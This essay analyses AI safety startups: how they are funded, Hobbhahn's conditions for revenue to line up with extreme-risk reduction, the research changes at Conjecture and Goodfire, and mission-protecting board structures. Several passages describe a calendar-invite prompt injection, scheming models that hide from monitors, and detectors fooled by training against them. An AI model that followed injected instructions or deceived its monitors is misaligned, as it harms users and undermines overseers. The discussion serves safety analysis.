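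Some of the OpenAI Foundation's largest funding announcements have little to do with AI safety. They include more than $125 million for public health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits in the United States (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Supporting Communities*). The foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services. Its resilience program is closer to AI safety. Manifund's list of AI safety funders put the foundation's giving for 2026 at $250 million.

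The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. A private foundation with $167 billion in investment assets would normally have to pay out about $8 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation can't give away most of its wealth without selling or donating shares. Either would shrink its stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors it supports.

### What small research charities can learn from the case

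OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing, and much of that money depended on the restructuring, which gave the two attorneys general great bargaining power. Their offices, along with lawyers and investment bankers, spent 18 months on the deal, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. A charity selling $1 million worth of software is unlikely to get that much attention. Its own directors may be the only people who can demand protections for it before the transfer, and they may be friends of the founders.

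The financial result is an even poorer guide for other charities. The foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion on the first day because OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users. Ought's product, Elicit, also had users when Ought sold it, but a typical research charity has no product, and a quarter of its new company could easily end up worthless.

Other parts of the case apply to charities of any size. A small charity could also end up with the same people on both boards, probably more easily than OpenAI, since it may have only three or five directors. It could accept money that becomes debt unless it restructures, which would leave its directors without a free choice about whether to do so. Donors who think a conversion betrays their gift may have only a few years to sue, and in that time a small company might still look much like the charity they supported.

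## Whether a product that sells can also reduce extreme risk

Apollo and other safety companies assume that they can support themselves with revenue from customers and still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping human control. In a personal essay published alongside Apollo's conversion in January 2026, Hobbhahn argued that this is possible, but only if what customers pay for is close to what reduces extreme risk. If the two are very different, he thinks starting a company is an actively bad idea, because the need for revenue will pull its staff toward less useful work.

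### The two conditions

Hobbhahn's first condition is that today's methods carry over to more capable systems. He is mainly concerned with AI that could competently run research projects that would take an expert six months or longer, and he expects it to be a scaled-up version of current models. If so, developers could adapt today's testing tools faster than they could build new ones. A monitor might also keep working even if people could no longer follow a model's written reasoning, because the model would still act through code and other software that they can read. Hobbhahn is less sure that his argument applies to far more capable AI, and he says it should not convince anyone who thinks safety mostly depends on theoretical breakthroughs.

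His other condition is that everyday failures resemble dangerous ones. Many companies will pay to stop an AI agent from leaking private data, but few worry that it might be scheming. Hobbhahn concedes that these problems differ in many ways, but he expects some overlap in the methods and defenses that work on both. A good interpretability technique might help with either problem, and strict limits on which files a program can open would hinder both a human thief and a misaligned model.

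The networking company F5 is buying Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a calendar invite. An agent reads the invite during its normal work, follows the instruction and exposes files and passwords. The agent has permission for every step, so a monitor can catch the attack only by comparing the agent's actions with its assigned job. The same comparison might catch an agent that had formed a harmful plan of its own. But the agent in this example isn't hiding anything, whereas a scheming model might know how the monitor works and choose actions that look like its usual work. Catching the calendar attack is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch scheming.

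Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most obvious candidate to meet both conditions, but added that this "has not yet been verified in practice." Apollo's Watcher has since found users, which supports the claim about demand. The claim about safety still needs evidence, such as a test showing that a monitor improved with customers' data catches more deliberate sabotage by a newer model than one developed without that data.

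### Revenue as feedback

Mawby and Landes, in their essay for BlueDot, call revenue a reality check. If nobody buys a product, people haven't heard of it, don't think it is worth the price or don't want it. A researcher on grants can spend years on the wrong problem without finding out. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* adds that customers may react within days or even seconds, while a donor-funded group typically raises money every 3 to 12 months. Paying customers would probably have told Coordinal's founder much sooner that the app was hard to use.

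Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, objects in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that customers usually want to improve their own lives immediately, not the world. She thinks the need to please customers massively distorts a company's work, while the need to please funders distorts a nonprofit's work only slightly, because most funders also want to do good. She recommends trying a nonprofit first and starting a company if the few funders who could pay for the work have refused.

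Mawby and Landes reply that research groups also have bad incentives, such as to publish at prestigious conferences and please grantmakers. The complaint is reasonable in a field with so few large funders, but it doesn't show that revenue is a better guide than grants. Manifund, which favors more safety companies, also treats revenue as only a proxy, because companies can make money from addictive products or by harming people who aren't their customers.

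Revenue is an especially poor guide to how well a product prevents rare failures. Suppose a monitoring company has 1,000 customers, whose AI agents leak 10,000 passwords and try to escape oversight ten times in one year. The monitor catches 9,900 of the leaks and one of the escape attempts. The engineers could improve it to catch either 50 more leaks or eight more escape attempts. Almost none of the customers will have had an escape attempt that year, so the engineers will get more praise, and probably more sales, for catching the leaks, even though catching the escape attempts could matter far more to everyone else.

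Customers can tell a company whether its tool is usable and catches common failures, but not whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Grantmakers can't observe that either, but they can choose to fund the tool anyway.

### Safer AI and faster AI

The "alignment tax" is the money or performance that a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. Some advocates of safety startups argue that the tax can be negative, meaning that safety work adds more to a product's value than it costs. For example, a bank might pay more for an agent if it can see what the agent did and reverse its mistakes. A negative tax would give AI developers a selfish reason to invest in safety.

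But if the bank trusts agents more, it will probably use more of them, and AI developers can spend the extra income on building more capable models sooner. A reader of Hobbhahn's essay who was considering building monitors raised this worry and suggested testing a project by asking whether it could also come from an AI developer that cares about safety only as far as it is profitable.

Apollo had considered the problem before it decided to build monitors. It thought the monitors were quite unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people already work on full-time, and it saw little harm in making ordinary programmers faster. The reader still worried that more profitable AI would attract more investment in new models.

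A rough calculation suggests how large the effect might be. According to Hobbhahn, IT security is about 5% to 10% of the IT market. If businesses spent a similar share of their AI budgets on monitoring, they would spend $10 to $20 on AI for every $1 of monitoring. If a tenth of that AI spending would not have happened without the monitoring, AI developers would gain $1 to $2 for every dollar a monitoring company earned. A safety startup with $10 million in revenue would then bring AI developers $10 million to $20 million, which is at most 0.04% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

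One startup therefore does little harm. It may also contribute little to safety, and both effects grow with its sales. Whether it does more good than harm still depends on how much its product reduces extreme risk.

Some critics go further and argue that AI's unreliability usefully slows its adoption, since businesses won't hand important work to a system that keeps making mistakes. Defenders of safety companies answer that developers are racing for money and national security, and would not slow down much without safety tools. They concede that public support for a pause might weaken if AI stopped making obvious mistakes.

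### Small compromises

While Apollo was still a nonprofit project, Hobbhahn warned in an online discussion about how founders drift toward commercial work. Some build a product only to pay for research, then move their best people to the product because the company's survival depends on it. Others set out to evaluate the most advanced models, then notice that only a few developers make them, while many businesses would pay for tests of ordinary systems. Hobbhahn feared that founders could easily justify each step. The steps are also hard to undo, because by then some investors and employees have joined for the product.

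Hobbhahn repeats the warning in his 2026 essay, using a case closer to Apollo's own business. A company sells safety evaluations to AI developers. The developers also want tests of what their models can do and practice tasks for training new ones, which are more profitable to sell. The founders could tell themselves that the extra income will pay for more safety research. Hobbhahn thinks such arguments are sometimes correct but finds it really hard to tell when, and he says he is personally concerned about motivated reasoning.

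The security company Palo Alto Networks recently used an argument of this kind. *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026) reports that it agreed in November 2026 to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which helps businesses train AI models. Chief executive Nikesh Arora said his company had to train AI applications to supervise them properly, because otherwise it wouldn't know how they were supposed to behave. He also said that training and securing AI for businesses could become bigger than everything the company does today.

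Arora may be right about supervision, and Palo Alto Networks has no safety mission to lose. But a safety startup that followed his reasoning would end up selling more capable AI, and its founders would struggle to know whether they had accepted that reasoning on its technical merits or because of the money.

Some startup advocates think founders should build whatever sells and return to safety later, with more money and a larger team. This assumes that the founders, the new team and the investors will still want to return.

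### What customers bought in 2026

Businesses are willing to pay for products that monitor and restrict AI. Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security platform, has more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue five quarters after its launch. That revenue is about 30% of what the thirteen funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025.

Security companies have also been buying startups. In December, F5 agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity, whose software identifies what each agent can reach and what it is meant to do, then enforces limits. In November, CrowdStrike said it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Fiddler AI, which probably accounts for about four-fifths of the price, tests agents before launch and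 then filters their inputs and outputs. Dreadnode attacks agents with more than 100 techniques to find their weak points. Fortinet bought Virtue AI, which protects AI systems while they run (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*).

These deals are weaker evidence of demand for protection against extreme risk, because the threats the sellers describe are mostly hackers, leaked data and malicious code.

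One objection to safety companies is that ordinary firms will supply any profitable product, so people who care about the mission should do the work that nobody will pay for. The deals also support this objection. CrowdStrike has already introduced a tool that safety researchers might have wanted to build themselves, a "kill switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting.

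Hobbhahn anticipated this objection. He thought people could create a market for safety products now, but that it would otherwise take years to appear. The predicted delay already looks doubtful for monitoring, because Prisma AIRS had gone on sale several months before he wrote. He also expected profit-driven firms to struggle because the people who understand advanced AI risks best mostly work at nonprofits or AI developers. But a large firm can buy a team with the skills it lacks, as Palo Alto Networks is doing with Applied Compute.

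His point about foresight is stronger. Ordinary firms mostly respond to failures that customers have already had, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. CrowdStrike's kill switch, for example, depends on an administrator noticing that an agent is behaving badly, and a scheming agent would try to avoid being noticed.

Mawby and Landes add that markets can leave obvious gaps for a long time. People could pay online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it easy for programmers to accept payments, dates from 2010. Mawby and Landes think getting a safety product to market six months earlier could make a real difference. That is a good reason to start a company whose product addresses extreme risk, but not one that only makes better password protection available six months sooner.

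A safety company's special contribution is therefore likely to be something its customers didn't ask for, such as a test for scheming in a product they bought to stop leaks. The product's revenue can fund that test, but a competitor without it would have lower costs and could charge less.

The company may also not stay independent for long. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, expects many kinds of AI security product to become features of larger platforms (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). These include tools that scan models for flaws and tools that detect hidden instructions like the one in the calendar invite. He expects products that control an agent's actions in real time to survive, which is good news for monitoring startups. If a larger company bought one, the buyer would decide whether to keep the test for scheming.

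### Who would pay for four kinds of work

| Kind of work | Likely customers | What they would pay for | Prospects as a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent monitoring | Businesses that use AI agents | Fewer leaks, deletions and attacks | Good, with strong competition |
| Interpretability | AI developers and companies that train their own models | Better models and explanations of failures | Plausible, but less proven |
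| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | A few AI developers and governments | Evidence for decisions about releasing or regulating a model | Enough for a small consultancy, but probably not for venture investors |
| Theoretical alignment | Almost nobody except donors | Knowledge that anyone can use once it is public | None |

Monitoring has the most customers because it prevents harm to the businesses that buy it. If an agent deletes a retailer's database, the retailer loses sales that day. A monitoring company short of money would keep working on such failures but would be tempted to cut its research on agents that deceive their monitors.

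Interpretability has fewer customers, but OpenAI was interested enough to consider buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times because, in the summer of 2026, staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI wanted to know why its models had misbehaved, which is close to what safety researchers want from interpretability.

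Goodfire also sells more ordinary improvements. Its *Our Series B* describes a platform that helps customers learn from their models and data, improve a model's behavior and monitor it in use. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Goodfire says it halved a model's hallucinations, or false statements, in one project, and one of its first customers was Prima Mente, a healthcare AI startup. A technique for finding out why a model invents medical facts might also show why another model deceives its developers, so interpretability fits Hobbhahn's idea of one method for both problems. But the same technique can help developers build more capable models. A company that needs revenue would probably keep whatever improves a customer's model within months and drop slower attempts to understand models in general.

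An evaluation of dangerous capabilities might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A retailer with a customer service chatbot has little reason to pay for this test, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. The remaining customers are a few AI developers and governments. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, an evaluator could employ a few dozen people but would have no obvious way to grow tenfold. Hobbhahn thinks that such work, which may be profitable but can't grow enough for investors, could suit a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a money-losing division of a larger organization.

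Evaluators who charge developers face the same conflict of interest as Apollo, and Manifund advises watchdogs not to take money from the AI developers they monitor. An evaluation company under pressure to grow would probably move toward general capability tests, training tasks or simulated attacks like Dreadnode's, which all have more buyers. Laws requiring outside evaluations could change this by making every developer of advanced AI a customer.

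Theoretical alignment looks for general principles or proofs, for example about how an AI system might reason about changes to its own goals. A useful result might take ten years, and competitors could use it for free once it was published. Hobbhahn thinks that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits known for theoretical work, probably should not be companies, and he says the same of most AI governance research. A company could employ a few theorists while donors or a profitable product paid for them, but if money ran short, it could cut their salaries without losing customers.

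## How research changed at Conjecture and Goodfire

Conjecture and Goodfire both took venture money from the start, so their histories are some evidence of how the need for revenue affects a research agenda. Conjecture replaced its first research program within a year, launched a transcription service and wound down in 2026. Goodfire has kept working on interpretability through three funding rounds, but it now also wants to use its tools to train models, which some safety researchers fear will spoil the tools.

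### How investment can move an agenda

Suppose an interpretability company has $6 million and spends $300,000 a month on 15 researchers and their computing, so its money will last 20 months. In month 6 it has two good papers and no customers, so the founders set a target of $1 million in yearly revenue and move five researchers to a product. The other ten publish less, partly because the product team keeps asking them for help and partly because the founders don't want competitors to copy their best methods. Three of the ten leave because they had joined to publish, and the founders replace them with engineers who want to build the product. The number of people working on the original research has now fallen from 15 to seven, although nobody decided to give it up.

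Outsiders can see some of these steps, but each has other possible causes.

| Step | What outsiders may see | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The money runs down | Size of the last round, number of staff | Groups that live on grants run out of money too |
| The founders set a revenue target | A product launch, named customers | The product may be a test of the research, as at Ought |
| Staff move to the product | Job advertisements, staff lists | The company may have hired extra people for the product |
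| The company publishes less | Gaps in its list of publications | Failed experiments, or secrecy for safety reasons |
| Researchers leave | New employers | Better offers, scientific disagreement |

When a company changes its research, a change of scientific view is the hardest cause to rule out. Researchers should change their agenda when their methods don't work, but founders who need revenue may also describe a commercial decision as a scientific one, perhaps sincerely. If the new work is no easier to sell, money probably did not cause the change.

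### Conjecture's turn in late 2022

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021. It raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture investors, and grew from four people to at least 22 by mid-2023. If each person cost $200,000 a year, $10 million would pay for a staff of 22 for about 27 months.

Conjecture's first research program ran from March to November 2022 and had no obvious buyers. Some staff worked on interpretability and tried sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into separate parts that people may be able to name, such as a part that responds to legal language. Others worked on concepts, including "simulator theory," which describes a language model as a system that can imitate many characters rather than as one agent with its own goals.

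In November 2022, Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation." Conjecture's *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems* defines this as building AI that has limited capabilities and reasons in ways people can understand and control. Such a system would design a bridge by following steps a human engineer might take, and its developers would know in advance which tasks it couldn't do. The idea resembles Ought's preference for checking a system's steps instead of only its results. Conjecture considered cognitive emulation a far simpler goal than aligning very capable AI with what people want.

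The company said it changed direction for scientific reasons. It had tried interpretability, simulators and several other ideas, and Conjecture's *2 Years* describes "many months of dead ends" before it turned to cognitive emulation. Leahy also came to distrust interpretability, and argued in a talk at MIT in March 2023 that the kind Conjecture had worked on would probably be dangerous on balance.

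But Conjecture was also losing possible funders at the time. In August 2022 it was discussing its plans with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 people who recommended grants for it. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, had also invested in Conjecture. FTX collapsed in November, the month of the turn. According to Conjecture's critics, the company also tried to raise a round from investors in the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work. That round largely failed, and Conjecture looked to ordinary venture investors instead.

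Conjecture probably turned to cognitive emulation mostly for scientific reasons, because the new agenda was extremely ambitious and would take years to sell. Money better explains Verbalize, a transcription service Conjecture launched in early 2023. Transcription has little to do with either research program, and competitors such as Otter were already selling it. Leahy planned to develop and test a series of product ideas using Conjecture's own language models, so he may have seen Verbalize as the first of several.

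The two researchers behind simulator theory, who publish under the joint pseudonym janus, left Conjecture in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the company dropped interpretability. They included Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the work on sparse autoencoders, who later helped found Apollo Research. Losing their subject was reason enough to leave, so their departure is only weak evidence that commercial pressure drove them out.

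### The critics and the company's reply

In June 2023, two anonymous critics from the AI safety community published an assessment of Conjecture. They estimated that about a third of its staff, or seven people, were working on products. They thought Verbalize seemed easy to use but no more powerful than free software, although they knew of no detailed test.

The critics expected investors to push Conjecture further in this direction. As far as they knew, many of the investors had little interest in alignment, so the company would need a path to profit before it could raise more. If Conjecture found a good product, a competitor with a better language model could copy it. Conjecture would then have to build a leading model or pay a leading AI developer for one, and either would add to the race it wanted to stop. Conjecture at one point described itself as building its own "state of the art"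 language models as the foundation for cognitive emulation. This fits the critics' prediction but doesn't confirm it, because Conjecture may have wanted the models only for research.

The critics also considered Conjecture's research poor. They preferred the papers of Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a similar budget and similarly inexperienced staff. Most of the work they judged dates from 2022, before Verbalize existed, so Verbalize can't explain its quality. The critics blamed a lack of experienced researchers and fast hiring, which venture money paid for but a large grant could have funded too.

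Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They said the critics had made errors, criticized plans Conjecture had already dropped, and relied mostly on confidential discussions with grantmakers. The critics replied that more than 90% of the assessment came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture's leaders agreed that their research output had been weak, which they had already admitted publicly. They didn't explain how they would balance profit and safety. They rejected the idea that investors and the market force AI developers to build superintelligence, saying that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building it because they wanted to.

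Accounts also differ on what Conjecture told its investors. The critics' sources said it presented itself as much more focused on products to venture investors than to the effective altruism community. An outside researcher who had talked to current and former staff had the impression that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce extreme risk. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the pitches. The disagreement matters because investors who knew they were paying for safety research would have less reason to demand products.

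The same researcher thought the critics were using the wrong standard, since Conjecture was trying many ideas quickly in the hope of one big success. Its early results on sparse autoencoders and a related technique had led several independent researchers to change direction. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, chief scientist Tom McGrath called the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders the most successful interpretability tools so far.

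Conjecture therefore gave up its promising research on interpretability. Leahy's doubts about the field explain this better than pressure from investors, since investors later put a lot of money into Goodfire, which also works on interpretability.

### From cognitive software to a policy nonprofit

Conjecture published little research after 2023. The three newest articles it lists are from 2024: an anniversary post, the transcript of a discussion held in December 2022, and a roadmap. The company may have done more research than it published, because it had a strict policy of keeping potentially dangerous results secret.

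In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Conjecture's Leahy and Alfour (2024) warned that AI on its current path was far more likely to undermine computer security and flood the world with poor content than to deliver its benefits. They still worried about advanced AI, but they now presented their answer as a way of building software, which they called "cognitive software." That is closer to something a company can sell.

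In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end after little more than four years. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a blog post that collects his views second-hand, reports that he said it ended after a product pivot. If that is accurate, turning to products didn't keep the company open.

Leahy became the US executive director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already advised. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* describes him as focused on policy solutions to the threat from superintelligent AI. He was interested in policy long before the company ended, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He may have come to think that laws were more urgent than research, but whatever his reason, he moved to a nonprofit to do work that has no customers.

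### Goodfire's three rounds

In an essay in late 2023, Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire and runs it, listed eleven ideas for alignment companies, including monitoring, security agents, data labeling and interpretability software. He had left RippleMatch, a recruiting company he had co-founded, because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. He expected to sell interpretability software to companies that needed to explain their models' behavior, probably by giving away the code and charging for support, but he thought it was still quite early for the field.

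Ho also described a broader type of company that would automate work, such as job interviews by phone, and do safety research along the way. His main concern was finding a business whose success depended on the safety research. Interpretability has an advantage here because the research is also the product.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Plans at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Tools for inspecting AI models |
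| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | More research, and a platform called Ember for inspecting and editing any model |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | More work on training, discoveries from scientific models, and basic research |

Goodfire's three funding rounds total $207 million, about 20 times what Conjecture raised in 2022. Anthropic invested in the second round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The third round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

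Goodfire's work has moved toward medicine and biology. It found a new class of biological signs of Alzheimer's disease by examining a model that the healthcare startup Prima Mente had built to study chemical marks on DNA. It also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization. A donor who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe would probably not have paid for the Alzheimer's work, although the methods might carry over to other models. Customers were only one reason for this work. Before Goodfire, McGrath had already worked at Google DeepMind on extracting new chess ideas from the AI system AlphaZero, and the ideas were good enough to teach to a grandmaster.

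Of these companies, Goodfire changed its research the least. It kept its subject and continued to publish after the $150 million round. In June 2026 it released work on why larger models learn more, on detecting when a model knows it is being tested, and on predicting what a model will learn from a customer's data. The work on detecting test awareness is useful to evaluators such as Apollo, though few ordinary businesses would pay for it. Goodfire was still spending new money at the time, so these releases don't show what it would cut if money ran short.

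### Training a model with the tool that measures it

Goodfire published its plan to use interpretability in training, which it calls "intentional design," the same day it announced the $150 million round. McGrath describes ordinary training as guesswork in which developers train a model, test it, change the data or the goals, and try again. He wants them to see what a model would learn from each example and choose what the model keeps.

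In McGrath's example, a developer trains a model on math problems with solutions written in pirate speech. The model gets better at math but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire can split each example's effect on the model into labeled parts, such as math and pirate speech. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns pirate speech another way, but McGrath says other algorithms can separate the two. In the future, an AI system with a written set of principles might decide which parts the model should learn from each example.

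This could help with safety, since models sometimes learn harmful behavior from data that looks harmless to people. McGrath also argues that the plan has scientific value because interpretability has lacked a good measure of progress. If researchers really understand part of a model, they should be able to use that understanding to make training produce the result they want.

The plan would also make the tools more valuable to customers, who would pay for better models more readily than for explanations. The direction of the change therefore doesn't help show whether money or science motivated it, although it did in Conjecture's case. The idea did at least predate 2026, because Goodfire had mentioned new ways to train and align models when it announced its $50 million round.

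The main objection is that a measuring tool may stop working once developers train a model against it. Suppose a model gives 100 dishonest answers in every 1,000, and a detector that reads its internal activity catches 90 of them. The developers then train the model with a penalty whenever the detector goes off, and afterward the detector catches only nine dishonest answers in every 1,000. The model may now give only ten dishonest answers, or it may still give 100, with the detector missing 91 of them. The detector's reading is the same in both cases, so the developers need another way to tell which is true.

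This would be a serious loss to anyone who hoped to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, a use that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. One critic predicted in a public discussion that Goodfire's policy would make interpretability harder overall.

McGrath agrees that simple versions of the method fail in this way. But in the project that halved a model's hallucinations, Goodfire's detector read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the model instead of the model being trained. The model being trained couldn't avoid the penalty just by rearranging its own internal activity. Goodfire says the detector could still find hallucinations in that model after training on billions of tokens.

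That result is encouraging, but a detector that still works after training against hallucinations could fail against deception, because a scheming model might be trying to hide something, while a model that invents a date is not.

McGrath's other answer is to use one set of tools in training and a different set for testing. Training applies its tools constantly, so they must take little compute. Developers might test a finished model only once before release, so they could have AI agents investigate it for a long time. He concedes that different tools may share assumptions about how models store information, so a model that evades one tool might also evade another. He also calls all the solutions hypothetical so far. In the discussion, he said he would endorse the technique for a leading model only if someone found a strong solution to this problem, which the critic called a substantial reassurance.

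### Customers and silence agreements

McGrath also wrote that Goodfire is not trying to create superintelligence through AI that repeatedly improves itself, and in the discussion he called this a commitment. The critic asked how Goodfire could keep it without refusing to serve the leading AI developers, who openly pursue that goal. McGrath thought it highly unlikely that they would be among Goodfire's primary customers, because the techniques would probably require major changes to how these developers train models and would be hard to sell without revealing how they work. A developer that knew how the techniques worked could easily do without Goodfire.

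The critic asked why Goodfire didn't promise to have no such customers, and McGrath didn't make that promise. He had already said that even a very good technique is worthless unless developers use it when it matters, and that he hadn't yet worked out how this would happen.

Goodfire has not ruled out working with leading AI developers. In 2025 it planned projects with "frontier model developers," and in 2026 it invited teams that build "high-stakes or frontier systems" to become partners, though that could also mean makers of scientific models. The critic thought that if a leading developer used Goodfire's technology, it would most likely do so by buying the company. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire, but Goodfire refused.

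Another participant in the discussion thought Goodfire's training plan was one of several directions and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath agreed. But the critic had heard the opposite from people who had worked with Goodfire or knew its staff well.

The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, some of them secret. McGrath accepted that this was a barrier to trust and declined to discuss the details, but said that Goodfire's default paperwork no longer contained such agreements. Former employees would know best whether customers had changed the research, so any agreements still in force make Goodfire harder to judge. The critic thought that somebody should study whether training against interpretability tools is safe, but didn't consider Goodfire the best group to do it because of the agreements and its commercial focus.

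### Other changes of direction

Encultured AI is another for-profit company that dropped its original plan. Andrew Critch and Nick Hay launched it in 2022 to build a video game in which researchers could test ideas about AI safety. It later moved into health care. Critch explained in October 2024 that he feared an economy run by AI might gradually stop serving human needs, and that he wanted to strengthen an industry whose purpose is to care for people. This reason reflects a change in his view of the danger, but the company also had a commercial reason to move, because health care has far more paying customers than safety experiments in a game.

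Critics have described a similar drift at EleutherAI, which had no shareholders. Leahy co-founded this volunteer research group in 2020. It built language models that anyone could download, partly so that safety researchers could study them. It depended on companies for computing power, and one of them, CoreWeave, also used EleutherAI's models in a paid service. Conjecture's critics suspected that EleutherAI produced little safety research partly because it wanted to please such sponsors, though they acknowledged that its models had helped safety researchers elsewhere.

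A handful of cases can't show how often investment changes research. These companies are also unusually visible, Conjecture because Leahy often spoke to the press and Goodfire because of its valuation. A small company that quietly studied the same problem for four years, or one that closed after six months, would attract much less discussion.

Charities also change direction without investors. Ought moved from experiments to a product while donations still funded it, and Apollo's interpretability work declined before Apollo became a company. Estimating the effect of investment would require following similar groups that started at the same time, some with grants and some with venture capital, including those that failed.

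## Board seats, trusts and share classes meant to protect the mission

A company can protect its mission through the structure of its board and shares. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status offers only weak protection, because a company can usually drop it without outside approval. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. A year later, xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation. Stronger protections give someone a vote or veto that shareholders can't easily take away.

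### Mission directors at Apollo

Apollo Research reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for mission directors, who may put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests and must be independent of the company and its funders. The board had three seats in January 2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo took the third.

A mission director can oppose a profitable deal solely for the mission's sake, whereas an ordinary PBC director has to balance mission and profit. Like any director, a mission director can also read the company's books, question its managers and resign in public, but has only one vote. As Apollo's board grows, it will go from one mission director out of three to one out of five, then two out of six. The other four directors could still outvote those two.

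Apollo's announcement leaves open who appoints the mission directors and who can remove them. In a Delaware company, shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. A charter can prevent this by letting a separate class of shares choose the director. When the company runs short of money, new investors may ask for board seats, which would reduce the mission directors' share of board votes.

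### Founders' extra votes and Luthien's empty seat

Luthien's founders hold Class B shares with seven votes each. If they own a fraction *f* of the company and all other shares have one vote, they have 7*f* / (1 + 6*f*) of the votes. They keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. If funding rounds reduced their stake to 20%, they would still have 64% of the votes.

The extra votes let the founders choose most of the directors and refuse a sale. Nobody appoints the founders, and other shareholders normally can't cancel the extra votes without the founders' consent. This arrangement keeps control with the founders, so it protects the mission only while they still put it first. It doesn't address Hobbhahn's worry that founders may talk themselves into commercial work.

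Founders may also have to give up control to raise more money. Fortune (2025) reported that if a company's performance is mediocre, investors in later rounds will ask for more traditional terms. Butler, an investor, told the magazine that some investors accept complete founder control at an AI startup because they expect that, at worst, a company like Microsoft would pay enough for the team to return their money. Investors in a safety company might make the same bet, and would then push for a sale to a large AI developer as soon as the company struggled.

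Luthien's charter also authorizes a "Class M" director, whom a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" would elect. Luthien has postponed the appointment, without setting a deadline, so that the structure can evolve as the company grows. The seat has no vote until it is filled. The founders can probably fill it on their own terms now, but investors may want a say in the choice after a funding round. In a crisis, investors could refuse to provide money unless the seat is removed.

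### Control that changes hands at a set valuation

In 2023, Conjecture's founders held most of the votes and venture investors owned about a third of the company. Anonymous critics of the company proposed a "springing" arrangement, in which the votes would pass to a board of outside advisers after some trigger, such as total investment above a threshold or signs that artificial general intelligence was near. The founders would keep their financial stake.

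A company could use its valuation as the trigger for ending the founders' control. They could then make quick decisions while the company was small, but would lose control once a lot of money was at stake. A valuation is also easier to check than signs of approaching AGI. But a $500 million trigger doesn't help a failing company that sells for $40 million. Founders who control the votes could also amend the charter just before the company reaches the trigger, unless the outside advisers already have the right to veto the change.

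### Special shares held by a charity

A charity can hold a share that carries special powers but little or no claim on profits. OpenAI's foundation, for example, appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares. A small charity that sells its software to a company could ask for a share with a veto over a later sale. The charity's board would decide when to use the veto, so the veto's independence would depend on the board's.

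*AI Governance*, an essay by the venture firm Variant, argues that the mission and the veto must both be specific and written into the charter, because the board can't rewrite the charter on its own. According to the essay, no court has held a company to its public benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first PBC statute. A court would struggle to enforce a clause that forbids "acts contrary to AI safety," but could more easily enforce one that requires the charity's written consent before the company sells itself, grants an exclusive licence to its software or stops publishing its test results.

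A veto that nobody can remove may deter investors. After Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the brand kept an independent board. During a dispute over Ben & Jerry's decision to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, seven US states divested pension holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and called the arrangement "ill-considered." A safety charity might want that much independence, but it should expect investors to pay less for shares or refuse to buy any.

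### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

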